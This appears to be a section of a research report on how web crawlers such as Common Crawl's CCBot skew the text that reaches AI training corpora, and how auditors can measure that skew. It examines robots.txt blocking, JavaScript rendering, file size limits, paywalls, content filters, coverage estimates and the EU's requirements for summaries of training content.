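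Blocking AI crawlers can reduce an outlet's traffic. Zhao and Berman (2026), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, followed 30 newspaper publishers and found that visits fell by about 7% in the six weeks after a publisher blocked AI crawlers, compared with publishers that hadn't yet done so. The estimate is uncertain, and the effect was no longer statistically clear after about 20 weeks. The loss is more direct when a site blocks crawlers that fetch pages for AI search. Zhou and colleagues found that blocking Perplexity's crawlers cut the visitors Perplexity sent to a site by 46–48%.

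Many publishers therefore refuse training but allow search. Among the 70 publishers in FT Strategies' sample, 39 fully blocked GPTBot but only 16 blocked OpenAI's search crawler. Zhu found that highly factual outlets restricted training crawlers more often than search crawlers by 18 percentage points, compared with 4 points for low-factual outlets. So the skew is probably larger in training data than in the pages a chatbot looks up.

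Blocking also takes some knowledge, which helps explain why size matters. About 75% of the newspapers that Zhao and Berman followed blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point, compared with less than 60% of the 500 largest news sites and less than 10% of top retailers. New tools are making blocking easier for small sites. In July 2024, Cloudflare introduced a one-click button to block AI crawlers, and Zhu found that restrictions on search crawlers then began to catch up with those on training crawlers. A year later, Cloudflare, which serves about 20% of the web according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Cloudflare blocks AI bots from scraping web content without permission*, made blocking the default for new sites. This default could narrow the gap between careful and careless outlets, because it also applies to owners who have never thought about AI.

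Blocking also varies widely by country. Thunderbit, a company that sells scraping software, reports that among news sites in the 10,000 most visited websites, 88% of German sites and 80% of French sites blocked AI crawlers in May 2026, but no Russian sites did. The EU's rules on machine-readable opt-outs may explain the high German and French rates. The sample must include few sites per country, but if the pattern holds more widely, a crawler that obeys robots.txt can collect from a much larger share of Russian news sites than German ones.

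### Licensing deals

Some publishers refuse crawlers because they hope to sell their articles themselves. The Conversation's *News sites are locking out the Internet Archive to stop AI crawling* (2026) reports that back catalogues have become valuable as training data, and that publishers now block the Internet Archive partly because AI crawlers could use it to get these articles for free.

A publisher's robots.txt file doesn't show whether it has a deal with an AI company. In July 2026, FT Strategies compared publishers' files with publicly announced agreements. The Associated Press blocks OpenAI's GPTBot despite having an agreement with OpenAI, and the Spanish newspaper El País blocks Perplexity's crawler although its owner is Perplexity's partner. In such cases, the AI company can receive articles through a private feed or an archive. TIME and The Wall Street Journal, whose owners have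 deals with OpenAI, allow OpenAI's crawlers. Six months earlier, BuzzStream had listed the Journal among the sites that blocked every AI crawler, so either the Journal had changed its rules or one of the checks was wrong.

Some agreements between news outlets and AI companies allow training, while others allow only live search or the display of summaries. Many of the terms are secret, so the public announcement of an agreement is weak evidence that a newspaper's articles are in a model's training data.

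Still, companies that can afford deals with publishers can recover some of the missing reporting. Common Crawl and the open corpora built from it don't get that text back, so the skew towards outlets that allow crawlers is probably stronger in open corpora than in the richest developers' training data. Nobody outside those companies can check this. Few publishers have such deals. The FT Strategies list covers 30 publishers' sites, and some of those agreements concern only Google's or Apple's news products. In Zhou and colleagues' data, 3,224 outlets had blocked at least one AI company's search or retrieval crawlers by the end of 2025.

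## Fetching pages: JavaScript, location, language and size limits

Even when robots.txt allows crawling, the crawler may get only part of a page, a different version from the one local readers see, or an error. The result depends on how the crawler requests pages and how the site delivers them.

### Pages that need JavaScript

A browser downloads a page's HTML file and then renders it by running the scripts the file refers to, usually written in JavaScript. These scripts can load more text. A static crawler skips rendering and stores the HTML as the server sent it.

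Here is what a local newspaper's server might send:

```
<html>
  <head><title>Council votes to close library | Valley Herald</title></head>
  <body>
    <div id="article"></div>
    <script src="/app.js"></script>
  </body>
</html>
```

In a browser, the script app.js fetches the article from the newspaper's database and puts it in the empty "article" section. A static crawler stores only the lines above. Text extraction reduces an 800-word article to its headline and the newspaper's name, and a filter that drops very short pages will probably remove those too. The crawler also can't follow any links in the article.

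CCBot is a static crawler, although Common Crawl's staff tend to mention this only in passing. Mohanadasan states outright that it never runs JavaScript. Some paywalls work only if the visitor runs JavaScript, and CCBot would not detect them, as Lindahl explained in a reply to Nayak (2025), in *Inquiry Regarding Web Crawling Practices and Access Permissions*. Developers can't render the pages later either, because the archive holds only the HTML and not the scripts, as Nagel told Shawn (2019), in *commoncrawl vs archive.org etc*.

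Google's crawler renders pages. Google announced in *Understanding web pages better* (2014) that its search index had begun to take account of scripts. Google's Martin Splitt said that Gemini uses the same rendering service as Googlebot, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's AI Crawler For Gemini, Google-Extended, Does Render JavaScript* (2025). The headline wrongly calls Google-Extended a crawler, but Splitt's point about rendering still holds.

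The evidence on the other companies is weaker and comes mostly from marketers. Clearwater Agency's *How AI Crawlers Read Websites and Why Your Content Might Be Hidden* reports that Applebot renders pages, while GPTBot and ClaudeBot read only raw HTML. It warns that a crawler's requests for script files in a server log are weak evidence that it runs them, since these crawlers download scripts without running them. In a small test in April 2026, GenBox's *Experiment* also found that ClaudeBot read only the HTML, while Googlebot ran the scripts. searchVIU's *AI Crawlers & JavaScript Rendering* surveyed 23 AI crawlers and found that 69% could not run JavaScript.

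If this is right, Google and Apple can train on pages that appear blank to the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Common Crawl. Findings about missing text in Common Crawl would apply fairly well to GPTBot and ClaudeBot, but not to Google's models.

### What rendering costs and what static crawls miss

Rendering takes far more computing power than static crawling. Goel, Zhu and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods in *Sprinter* on 10,000 pages from 100 sites, using a server with 16 processor cores. The server handled 12% as many pages per second with Chrome as with a static crawler. The network connection limited the static crawler, while Chrome used up all the processing power. Running scripts accounted for about half of Chrome's computing time.

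Even with scripts switched off, Chrome processed only 17 pages per second, so full rendering takes at least 0.9 seconds of one core's time per page. At that rate, rendering the 2.2 billion pages of the November 2026 crawl in two weeks would take at least 1,700 cores. In early 2023, Common Crawl fetched about 3 billion pages in two weeks with 20 two-core machines, according to Nagel. Goel and colleagues' crawler, Sprinter, reduces this work by rendering a few pages per site and reusing the results on the others. It was five times as fast as crawling with a browser alone.

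It is less clear how much text static crawls miss. On the median page, Goel and colleagues' static crawler missed 32% of the bytes that Chrome fetched, but those bytes include images, fonts and scripts, so the share of text it missed could be much smaller or larger.

Zyte looked at page content and reports that 40.6% of sites require JavaScript. For nearly a third of those sites, the scripts are only cosmetic, while another 29% of them, or about 12% of all sites, are blank without scripts. Without JavaScript, the median site loses 76% of its content in real estate, restaurants and travel, and 31% in mass media. Zyte doesn't report how many sites it tested, and it sells tools that get around this problem.

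Other evidence suggests a smaller loss. Babbar, a French company that crawls more than 3 billion pages a day for its marketing tools, reports in *The influence of JavaScript frameworks on web crawling* that very few pages changed much in size when their scripts were run. Both results could be right if many sites use scripts heavily on some pages, such as search and booking pages, but not on the articles that make up most of a crawl.

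No study has linked the text lost this way to viewpoint. Zyte's figures give some reason to expect a modest effect. Only 29% of public policy sites and 33% of religious sites require JavaScript, compared with 66% of restaurant sites, so the sites most likely to argue about politics or belief are among the easiest for crawlers to read. The share of sites requiring JavaScript varies little between countries, at 47.5% in the United States, 46.3% in China and 44.7% in Russia. Among news outlets, the loss probably depends on their publishing software. Reader comments may be lost more often than articles, because many sites load comments with JavaScript.

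### A crawler in Virginia that asks for English

CCBot runs in a data centre in Northern Virginia. Each request it sends includes an Accept-Language header, which lists the visitor's preferred languages. In early 2023 CCBot's header listed American English first, then any other English. Nagel lists the crawler's location and this header as reasons why English may be overrepresented, since a multilingual site may use either one to decide which version to send.

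CCBot can collect both the French and English editions of a newspaper if they have separate addresses. If the site uses one address and chooses the language by header or location, CCBot gets only the English edition, and the French text never enters the archive. This can change the viewpoint collected as well as the language. For example, a state broadcaster's English service addresses foreigners and may cover a war or an election quite differently from its domestic service.

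Some sites also refuse visitors from certain countries. A government site that admits only domestic visitors will block CCBot, as will one that rejects traffic from foreign data centres. The best available check on this is only a loose guide, because it tested whether hosts supported IPv6, a newer system of internet addresses, and not whether they would send the same page to every country. Common Crawl ran the test in 2026 on the top million web hosts, from five places on three continents. One location was enough to estimate the overall rate of support, but 5,530 hosts, about 0.6%, apparently behaved differently depending on where the request came from.

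Distance also slows the crawler down. The table shows Nagel's figures for several domain endings.

| Domain ending | Seconds per 100 KiB | Average page (KiB) | Seconds per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 0.67 | 153 | 1.03 |
| .ru (Russia) | 0.77 | 124 | 0.95 |
| .de (Germany) | 0.89 | 125 | 1.11 |
| .jp (Japan) | 1.36 | 92 | 1.24 |
| .vn (Vietnam) | 1.54 | 127 | 1.95 |
| .ir (Iran) | 1.65 | 116 | 1.92 |
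| .cn (China) | 1.84 | 63 | 1.16 |

The average page on a Chinese site takes only 13% longer to fetch than one on a .com site. Chinese sites are almost three times as slow per kilobyte, but their pages are much smaller. Vietnamese and Iranian pages take nearly twice as long as .com pages.

A site's distance from the crawler should usually have only a small effect on how much of it is crawled, although Nagel suggests that the crawl favours nearby sites because they respond faster. CCBot waited at least five seconds between requests to the same host, so each page took about 6 seconds in total for .com and 7 for .vn. At 7 seconds per page, it could fetch more than 170,000 pages from one host in two weeks, which is above the 2022 limit of 150,000. An unreliable server probably loses more pages than a distant one, because CCBot waits longer and longer after repeated errors.

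### Languages and their speakers

English made up about 41% of a mid-2026 crawl, according to Burns, down from 46.6% of pages in 2022. In 2022, Russian made up 5.9% of pages, German 5.6%, Chinese 4.7% and Spanish 4.4%, according to Nagel. German had more pages than Chinese, although Chinese has many times as many speakers. Russian's share had fallen by more than a third since 2018, when it was 9.3%.

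Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* lists 122 languages that each had less than 0.1% of pages in the August 2026 crawl. The table combines two of Keenable's examples with the size of that crawl. The English row uses Burns's share and roughly 1.5 billion speakers, including second-language speakers.

| Language | Share of pages | Speakers | Pages per 1,000 speakers |
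|---|---|---|---|
| English | about 41% | about 1.5 billion | almost 600 |
| Gujarati | 0.0127% | 65.5 million (native) | 4 |
| Amharic | 0.0046% | 35 million (native) | 3 |

Keenable's headline figure of 1.7 billion native speakers is less reliable than the page shares. The software-generated report has traceable speaker numbers for only seven of the 122 languages, and those seven together have about 114 million speakers.

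The crawler's settings can explain only part of these gaps. Many Gujarati speakers also read and write Hindi or English online, and even if every multilingual site sent CCBot its English version, that would not produce a ratio of 140 to 1. The fall in the English share since 2022 also shows that other choices matter, such as which sites the crawler visits. No one has published an estimate of how much English the header and location add. The seeds that speakers of smaller languages submit can help CCBot find their sites, but it may still receive the English versions.

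### Long documents

CCBot stops reading a file at a fixed size. The limit was 1 MiB (about a million bytes) until March 2025, when Common Crawl raised it to 5 MiB. *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (Foppiano, 2026) cites Common Crawl figures showing that, with the higher limit, the share of files CCBot cut short fell from 2.2% to 0.04% for HTML pages and from 25.7% to 6.8% for PDFs.

Foppiano, who works at Common Crawl, studied how much text the cuts remove, using 7.9 million PDFs from a 2021 crawl that other researchers had downloaded again in full. Long documents hold most of the text. Half of it comes from 3% of the PDFs that contain any, and these files often exceed the limit.

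To test how much text can still be read from a shortened file, Foppiano cut the complete files at 1 MiB and tried to extract their text with two common programs. One recovered 11.4% of the text and the other 1.4%. A PDF keeps the table that locates its contents at the end, so cutting off the end can make the whole file unreadable, while an HTML page is still readable up to the cut.

| Limit | PDFs cut short | Share of all PDF text in those files | Share of all PDF text lost |
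|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MiB | 23.1% | 63.1% | 55–62% |
| 5 MiB | 5.9% | 30.2% | about 26–29% |

The last figure comes from applying the recovery rates Foppiano measured at 5 MiB (13.2% and 2.4%) to the text in the affected files. The figures in the 5 MiB row are all estimates of how the new limit would affect the 2021 files, not measurements of a recent crawl.

The new limit therefore halves the loss but still leaves more than a quarter of the text uncollected. Foppiano argues against simply raising the limit again, because the largest files would still exceed it, and recommends a separate policy for large PDFs. Developers can also download the shortened files again themselves. Doing so recovered 53.5% of these files for FinePDFs, a corpus of about 3 trillion tokens.

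The size limit matters little for corpora built from HTML pages, such as FineWeb. In corpora that include PDFs, it puts publishers of long documents at a disadvantage. Such a corpus may lose all of a think tank's 300-page illustrated report but keep a rival's two-page summary. Foppiano didn't sort the files by subject or publisher, so it is unknown whether governments, universities or campaigners lose the most.

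### Paywalls and logins

According to Lindahl's reply to Nayak, CCBot never logs in to a site or sends cookies, the small files that sites use to recognise returning visitors. It therefore can't read private groups or members-only forums. How much it can read of a newspaper with a paywall depends on whether the paywall runs on the site's server or in the reader's browser.

Some newspapers' servers send non-subscribers just the first few paragraphs, and CCBot stores only those. Others send everyone the full article along with a script that hides it from people who haven't paid. CCBot doesn't run the script, so it stores the whole article. A paywall that uses cookies to count free articles may also fail to stop CCBot, because it looks like a new visitor each time.

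This explains much of the dispute between Common Crawl and *The Atlantic*. The magazine's investigation found millions of articles in the archive that readers normally have to pay for, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. Common Crawl's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) replied that it does not go "behind paywalls" or use any method to evade restrictions. Both can be true if the server sends the article to anyone who requests it. In *Questions on News Common Crawl data* (2025), Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, gave another explanation, which is that publishers often leave articles open for 7 to 30 days to attract search engines, and CCBot sometimes fetches them before they close.

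Server-side paywalls probably add to the skew from robots.txt, since they remove text from subscription newspapers but not from free sites. Paywalls that rely on scripts don't have this effect. The net effect on the mix of viewpoints is impossible to estimate without a count of how many newspapers use each kind.

### Bot defences

Many sites test whether a visitor is a person. A common test first sends a short page with a script that normal browsers run. The site sends the real page only after it receives the script's result, so a crawler that doesn't run JavaScript fails, however politely it behaves. Zyte found CAPTCHAs on about a quarter of sites and other anti-bot software on about a fifth. These sites may not challenge every visitor, so the share that stops CCBot could be lower.

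Cloudflare and similar companies can block a crawler before its request reaches the site, sometimes without the owner's knowledge. Cloudflare also writes robots.txt files for its customers, and Mohanadasan reports that 3.8 million domains got their first one this way.

Site owners can check for hidden blocks by requesting their home page twice, once under CCBot's name and once under a browser's. If only the request under CCBot's name fails, something is blocking that name, as Joe Youngblood's *How to Run an AI Visibility Audit* explains. But this test can give a false alarm, because Common Crawl publishes the internet addresses that CCBot uses, and a firewall can therefore admit the real crawler while rejecting other requests that use its name. Likewise, some of the sites that refused the imitation ClaudeBot in the server test by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues might have admitted the real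 one.

Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, identifies itself and doesn't route requests through home internet connections to look like an ordinary reader. A crawler that did route requests this way, and ran a full browser, could collect more from sites with strong defenses against bots. Text from those sites may therefore be more common in the training data of developers who use such crawlers than in Common Crawl.

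### How failures appear in the crawl records

In each crawl, CCBot fails to fetch a large share of the URLs on its list. According to Nagel, the list for one crawl in early 2023 contained 4 billion URLs from 45 million domains, and CCBot fetched 3 billion of them from 35 million domains. About 10 million domains therefore supplied no pages. The causes include robots.txt bans, error codes, network problems and failures of Common Crawl's own machines.

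A server answers each request with a status code, such as 200 for success. Since 2016, Common Crawl has kept responses with codes other than 200 in a separate archive, which developers of training corpora have little reason to use.

| Problem | What CCBot typically receives | Where the response goes |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt ban | Nothing, since it doesn't request the page | No page; the robots.txt file goes in its own archive |
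| Firewall refusal | Code 403 | Separate archive |
| Too many requests | Code 429 | Separate archive |
| Login required | A redirect to the login page | Separate archive |
| Challenge page | Code 403, or code 200 on some sites | Separate archive, or main archive if the code is 200 |
| Paywall on the server | Code 200 and a few paragraphs | Main archive |
| Article loaded by script | Code 200 and an almost empty page | Main archive |

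The last two problems, and some challenge pages, look like successful captures. A researcher who counts an outlet's pages in the index could find thousands of captures and conclude that the crawl covers the outlet well, even if none of them contains a full article. Checking for this requires the text itself, and one simple method is to search the stored HTML for a sentence that readers see on the live page.

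Refusals are easier to find, but their causes are hard to identify. Common Crawl's crawler statistics group status codes into broad categories, so researchers can't use them to count the sites that blocked CCBot on purpose. The separate archive keeps the individual codes, which would let researchers compare refusals across rated news outlets. A 403 code still wouldn't show whether the publisher, its hosting company or a default setting had refused the crawler.

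## Measuring the skew in a crawl

Anyone can count the pages that Common Crawl holds from a group of sites, but the count means little until an auditor compares it with what the group publishes. To find out which steps of the crawl left pages out, the auditor also has to count the same group's pages at each step.

### A stage-by-stage audit

An audit of this kind has four steps:

1. Choose a reference population, such as the pages of all the news sites in a national press directory.
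2. Label each domain, for example by political leaning, owner or language.
3. Count each group's share of the addresses the crawler discovered, the pages it fetched and the final training corpus.
4. Divide each share by the share at the stage before.

Suppose that opposition outlets in an invented country publish 30% of its news pages.

| Stage | Opposition's share | Ratio to the stage before |
|---|---|---|
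| Reference population | 30% | |
| Discovered addresses | 27% | 0.90 |
| Fetched pages | 18% | 0.67 |
| Final corpus | 15% | 0.83 |

The three ratios multiply to 0.50, so the opposition's final share is 15%, half its share of the reference population, which is a skew of −15 percentage points. Fetching, which includes the robots.txt check, caused most of the loss. If the fetching ratio were 1 and the others stayed the same, the final share would be 22.5%. Perfect discovery alone would raise it only to 16.7%, and a neutral filter alone to 18%.

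The ratio compares the share of the opposition's addresses that the crawler fetched with the share it fetched overall, so a ratio of 0.67 doesn't mean that it missed a third of the opposition's pages. If the crawler fetched 75% of all addresses, as CCBot did in early 2023, a ratio of 0.67 means that it fetched 50% of the opposition's and 84% of everyone else's.

Another source of error is that crawl records count pages, while developers usually measure a corpus in tokens. If opposition articles are unusually long, the opposition's share will seem to rise from the crawl to the corpus even if the filter removes nothing. The auditor should therefore count the fetched text in tokens as well as pages.

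Common Crawl publishes most of the data needed to measure the skew. Each release includes the captured pages, their extracted text, an index of addresses, the robots.txt files and the failed responses, according to Common Crawl's listing for its November 2025 crawl. With these, an auditor can distinguish bans, errors and pages with little text at the fetching stage. The releases don't include the CrawlDB, which holds the discovered addresses. The web graph is the best substitute, but it lists hosts and domains, not pages.

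A single crawl can also make some groups look smaller than they are. Common Crawl explained in July 2026 that CCBot returns less and less often to pages that rarely change, so a site of old essays may have few pages in the latest crawl and many in earlier ones. A better measure is the number of pages that the CrawlDB marks as fetched and still fresh. Common Crawl is testing a dataset, Host Index v2, that includes this number for each host. Until it is ready, an auditor can combine a year or more of crawls and count each address once.

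Even millions of pages may not give a precise result, because one broadcaster can supply much of a group's text. A simple check is to repeat the calculation without the largest domain in each group. If the skew disappears, it reflected one publisher rather than a viewpoint.

### Choosing the reference population

The reference population should come from somewhere other than the crawl. In Lawenda's Slovak sample, sites that block CCBot were much more common among domains missing from the Common Crawl-based list, so an audit that started from that list would miss many of the sites that block the crawler. The donated list of Arabic domains has the same weakness, since it came from earlier crawls.

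Press directories and media ratings are more independent, but an auditor should keep the many sites they leave out as a separate "unrated" group. Otherwise, rated news sites could fall from 5% of a corpus to 2%, and the audit would not show it if the balance between left and right stayed the same. Lists of popular sites cover more of the web but reflect the people whose browsing they record, so a list based on Chrome users works poorly for China.

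An auditor who compares crawls from 2015 and 2025 should also label each outlet by its owner and editorial status at the time of each crawl, or at least check whether the trend holds under older labels, as Li and colleagues did for state media.

It is safest to compare a crawl with both what publishers publish and what people read, and to report both results. The first comparison, made page for page, tests whether the crawler treats publishers equally. The second uses audience figures and is the relevant one for judging whether a model reflects a country's readers.

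### Separating the crawler from the filter

Filters discard most of the text in a crawl, often more than 90%, but they can still add less skew than the crawler. A filter that removes 90% of every group's text has a ratio of 1 and adds no skew. In the invented example, if the filter keeps 10% of all pages, it keeps 8.3% of the opposition's and 10.4% of everyone else's. The crawler fetched a far larger share of the pages it knew about but treated the two groups much less equally.

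The crawler causes some losses that appear at the filtering stage. For example, CCBot stored some articles without their text because the pages need JavaScript to load it. An auditor should check the stored pages before attributing a loss to the filter.

Low counts of a group's text in a finished corpus could come from the web, the crawler or the filter. The clearest way to test the filter is to run it on a fixed set of texts from the groups being compared. *Data Caricatures* (2025) ran 16 automated filters on texts in African American Language and in mainstream English, including texts from RedPajama-v2, an open corpus based on Common Crawl. It also found that African American Language was often underrepresented and misrepresented in open training corpora. The study followed up a 2021 finding by Dodge and colleagues that the banned-word list used to make C4 removed a disproportionate amount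 of text in the dialect.

Newer work suggests that word lists are still a problem. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four filters on sentences from 102,727 English documents in a 2024 crawl. The filters were a list of sexual terms used in making C4, a list of slurs, and two classifiers trained to detect toxic or abusive text.

| Sentences that mention | Flagged by the list of sexual terms |
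|---|---|
| Transgender people | 76.8% |
| Cisgender people | 48.5% |
| Women | 61.4% |
| Men | 47.3% |

These rates cover only the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. Within that set, the list of sexual terms flagged most of the sentences about transgender people. The rates don't measure how often the filters flag such sentences overall, which would require also counting mentions of each group in the sentences that passed every filter.

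The filters also disagreed with one another. The list of slurs flagged sentences about transgender people less often than sentences about cisgender people (3.5% against 5.7%). The list of sexual terms flagged 99.3% of sentences that mention Central Americans, while one of the classifiers flagged 0.4%. The 99.3% rate may mean that many of those sentences came from similar pages, such as adult sites.

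Two linguistics students then judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so this figure isn't the filters' usual error rate. The students wanted to keep 54 sentences because the sentences expressed political views. One of these accused the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in voters, and all four filters let it through. Filters designed to catch sex and abuse may affect identity groups more directly than political camps.

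Filters that select for quality can have a different effect. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) measured how many mentions of named people various filters removed from Common Crawl text. The quality filters had their greatest impact on mentions of men and left most of the toxic text in place, so removing abuse doesn't explain the lost mentions. One filter's bias may not apply to another, so an auditor has to test the filters that the developer used.

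### Estimating coverage from repeated crawls

Auditors also want to know how much of the web a crawler missed. Researchers connected with Common Crawl have adapted a method biologists have used since the 1890s to count fish. A biologist marks 100 fish, releases them and later catches another 100. If 20 of these have marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the lake's fish, so the lake holds about 500.

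Two crawls work like two catches, except that web pages also disappear between them. Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026), in *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage from Longitudinal Set Intersections*, allow for this with a simple model. A fixed fraction of pages survives from one crawl to the next, new pages replace the rest, and every crawl takes a random sample of the same size. A page from one crawl appears again k crawls later only if it survives that long and the later crawl happens to include it:

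share found again after k crawls = coverage × survival^k

Suppose 40% of the pages in one crawl appear in the next, and 32% in the one after that. Dividing 0.32 by 0.40 gives a survival rate of 0.8 per crawl. Dividing 0.40 by 0.8 gives coverage of 0.5, so each crawl captures half of the reachable pages. With more than two overlaps, researchers plot the logarithm of each overlap against time and fit a straight line. The slope gives the survival rate, and the line's height at time zero gives the coverage.

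Paris and colleagues applied this model to the German Academic Web, an archive of 15 crawls of German university sites between 2013 and 2021. Each crawl started from about 150 universities and stopped at roughly 100 million records. They estimated coverage at 46%, and 73% of addresses survived each year. The model therefore predicts that about 39% of the addresses in one crawl will appear in a crawl six months later. The model fitted the archive well, and the survival rate matches earlier studies in which half of web pages disappeared within about two years.

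*Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) studied 51 of Common Crawl's crawls from 2020 to 2025, counting domains instead of pages. It checked the overlaps between crawls against the total number of different domains found as crawls accumulate. In the example with coverage of 0.5 and survival of 0.8, the simple model predicts that if the first crawl finds 100 pages, the second will add 60 new ones and the third 44. The model is wrong if the real totals differ from its predictions.

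The two measures gave different results for Common Crawl. The researchers could largely reconcile them by dividing the domains into a permanent core that every crawl captures and a remainder that changes. The core made up about 40% of the domains, and they estimated coverage at about 78%. For the German archive, the same model produced a core of 6% and coverage of 51%.

The size of Common Crawl's core is uncertain. The paper's formula for overlaps uses the core's share of all reachable domains, but under its model the formula should use the core's share of a single crawl, which is larger. If the 40% estimate was calculated from the overlaps, the core is probably closer to a third of reachable domains. The two measures also still give different estimates of coverage outside the core, which suggests that those domains, too, have unequal chances of being captured.

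### Why uneven sampling breaks the simple model

In a hypothetical web of 1,000 pages that never disappear, a crawler always takes 200 popular pages and has a one in four chance of taking each of the other 800. A typical crawl then has 400 pages, so its true coverage is 40%. The next crawl will again include all 200 popular pages and about 50 of the 200 others that the first captured. The overlap is about 250 of 400 pages, so the coverage estimate under the simple model would be 62.5%.

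If a fifth of the less popular pages disappear between crawls, the overlaps are 60% after one crawl and 58% after two. The simple formula now gives 62% coverage and 97% survival, but the true figures are 40% and 84%. Repeated visits to the same popular pages make the archive look more complete and the web look more stable than they are.

In 1998, Lawrence and Giles estimated the size of the web from the overlap between search engines' indexes. The engines tended to index the same pages, which made the web look smaller than it was. Dobra and Fienberg allowed for this when they reanalysed the data in 2004, and their estimate was about two and a half times the original, as Paris and colleagues recount.

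Common Crawl samples very unevenly by design, because it gives high-ranking domains larger page budgets and revisits them more often. Its 78% figure applies to domains rather than pages, so a domain with a million pages counts as covered once the crawler fetches one of them.

### Coverage and balance

A crawl can have high coverage and still be skewed. Suppose mainstream outlets publish 80% of all pages and smaller outlets publish the rest. A crawler that captures 95% of the mainstream pages and 70% of the others has 90% coverage overall, but the smaller outlets' share falls from 20% of all pages to under 16% of the crawl. A random 1% sample of the same pages would have almost no skew, despite its low coverage.

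To make coverage useful for studying viewpoints, researchers could estimate it separately for each labelled group of domains. Paris and colleagues plan something similar for domains of different rank. If most government outlets belong to the permanent core and most of their critics don't, the government outlets will appear in every crawl and the critics in only some.

The estimates also leave out everything the crawler could never capture. Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl reached 33.1 million domains. If that was 78% of the reachable domains, about 42 million were reachable, but the web graph for June to August lists 119.7 million. The estimates therefore leave out most of the domains Common Crawl knows about, including sites that ban CCBot.

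If thousands of newspapers ban CCBot, they drop out of both the crawl and the reachable web, so the estimated coverage may hardly change. For a while the bans would look like ordinary turnover, because a newspaper that blocks the crawler is counted in the model the same way as one that has closed.

### What outsiders can learn about private crawls

No AI company publishes the lists of addresses that such calculations need. The main source of information is the summary of training content that EU law requires, which should include data an auditor could use. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), a developer must list the top 10% of the domains it scraped for training, ranked by how much content came from each. Small and medium-sized companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

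With such a list, an auditor could check which rated news outlets are missing. A company that scraped 30 million domains would have to name 3 million, probably enough to include most large publishers. But under the template, companies don't have to report how much text came from each domain, so the auditor couldn't measure each outlet's share. The list would also leave out the smallest 90% of domains, which probably include most community sites and minor political blogs.

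The rules treat Common Crawl separately, as a public dataset. A developer has to name any public dataset that supplies more than 3% of its public data of a given type, such as text. If it used only part of the dataset, it has to explain how it chose that part. It doesn't have to list the domains in the dataset. It also doesn't have to disclose how much of the training data came from each source, because the Commission wanted to protect trade secrets.

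The obligation took effect in August 2025 for new models, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. The Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market.

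By August 2026, AIAL, the Dublin group that grades these summaries, had found no developer that had published such a list. The Commission's wording may have given developers an excuse, because the template asks for a list of domain names but the accompanying notice describes a summary of that list "in a summarised narrative form".

AIAL gives the GPT-6 Astra summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 gets a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Google's summary for Gemini 3 Pro gets a C+ and a C. Small open projects do better. Baguettotron and Monad, two models from the company Pleias, get top marks in both categories.

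High marks for transparency about crawled data don't necessarily mean that a developer has revealed its crawl, because a developer that crawls nothing can complete that part of the form perfectly by ticking "No". Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, explain the grading method and apply it to the five summaries they could find in January 2026. Three of the summaries scored 100% in this category. One was for a model that used only licensed data, and the other two probably scored well because their developers had no crawling of their own to report.

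OpenAI reports that it takes steps to apply robots.txt rules for GPTBot to public datasets as well as to its own crawl. A newspaper that blocks GPTBot but allows CCBot may therefore be in Common Crawl but not in GPT-6 Astra's training data. To estimate what OpenAI could have used, an auditor should remove such sites from Common Crawl before counting. The estimate would still be rough, because OpenAI applies the rules only where they are "available" for a dataset's domains and doesn't specify whether it uses old or current robots.txt files.

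Even a complete list of domains would show only the result of the process. In the invented example, an auditor could discover that the opposition was underrepresented, but not that fetching caused most of the underrepresentation. The list would not show which addresses a private crawler discovered, what page budgets it set, which requests failed or what text the filters removed.

The European Commission recommends that developers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped and used content from a domain that isn't on the published list. If every outlet in a press directory asked the same developer, the answers would amount to a small audit, with a reference population that the developer didn't choose. But answering is voluntary, and a developer that replied only to some outlets would skew the sample.

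## Whether the skew changes what models say

A skewed crawl changes a chatbot's answers only if it shifts the mix of text in the training corpus, that shift changes the model, and post-training doesn't undo the effect. Post-training is the later stage that uses example conversations and ratings of answers to turn a text predictor into an assistant.

Researchers have mostly tested these steps separately. Page counts and blocking rates suggest that a crawler's rules can shift a corpus, and experiments show that enough political text of one kind can shift a model. The effect of post-training is less clear because the main evidence comes from comparing existing models and datasets.

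### State-scripted text in Chinese corpora

The most detailed evidence concerns Chinese state media. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) reports six studies that follow state media text from open corpora to the answers of commercial chatbots.

The researchers used two collections of what they call state-coordinated media: 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier work had linked to central government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They searched for five-word sequences from these articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a multilingual corpus filtered from Common Crawl. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared so much wording with the articles that human readers generally suspected copying.

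The share was much higher in documents about politics, ranging from 3% to 24% for the leaders and institutions the researchers searched for. In documents about football or the weather, it was close to the overall rate.

The researchers found 41 times as many of these documents in CulturaX as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. This ratio compares text copied anywhere on the web with pages from a single site. When they searched for copies of Wikipedia's text in the same way, the ratio fell to 12.

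Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a crawler that skipped all those sites would still collect most of the text. Counts based on outlets' own sites, such as Li and colleagues' audit of state media in FineWeb, would miss the copies on other sites.

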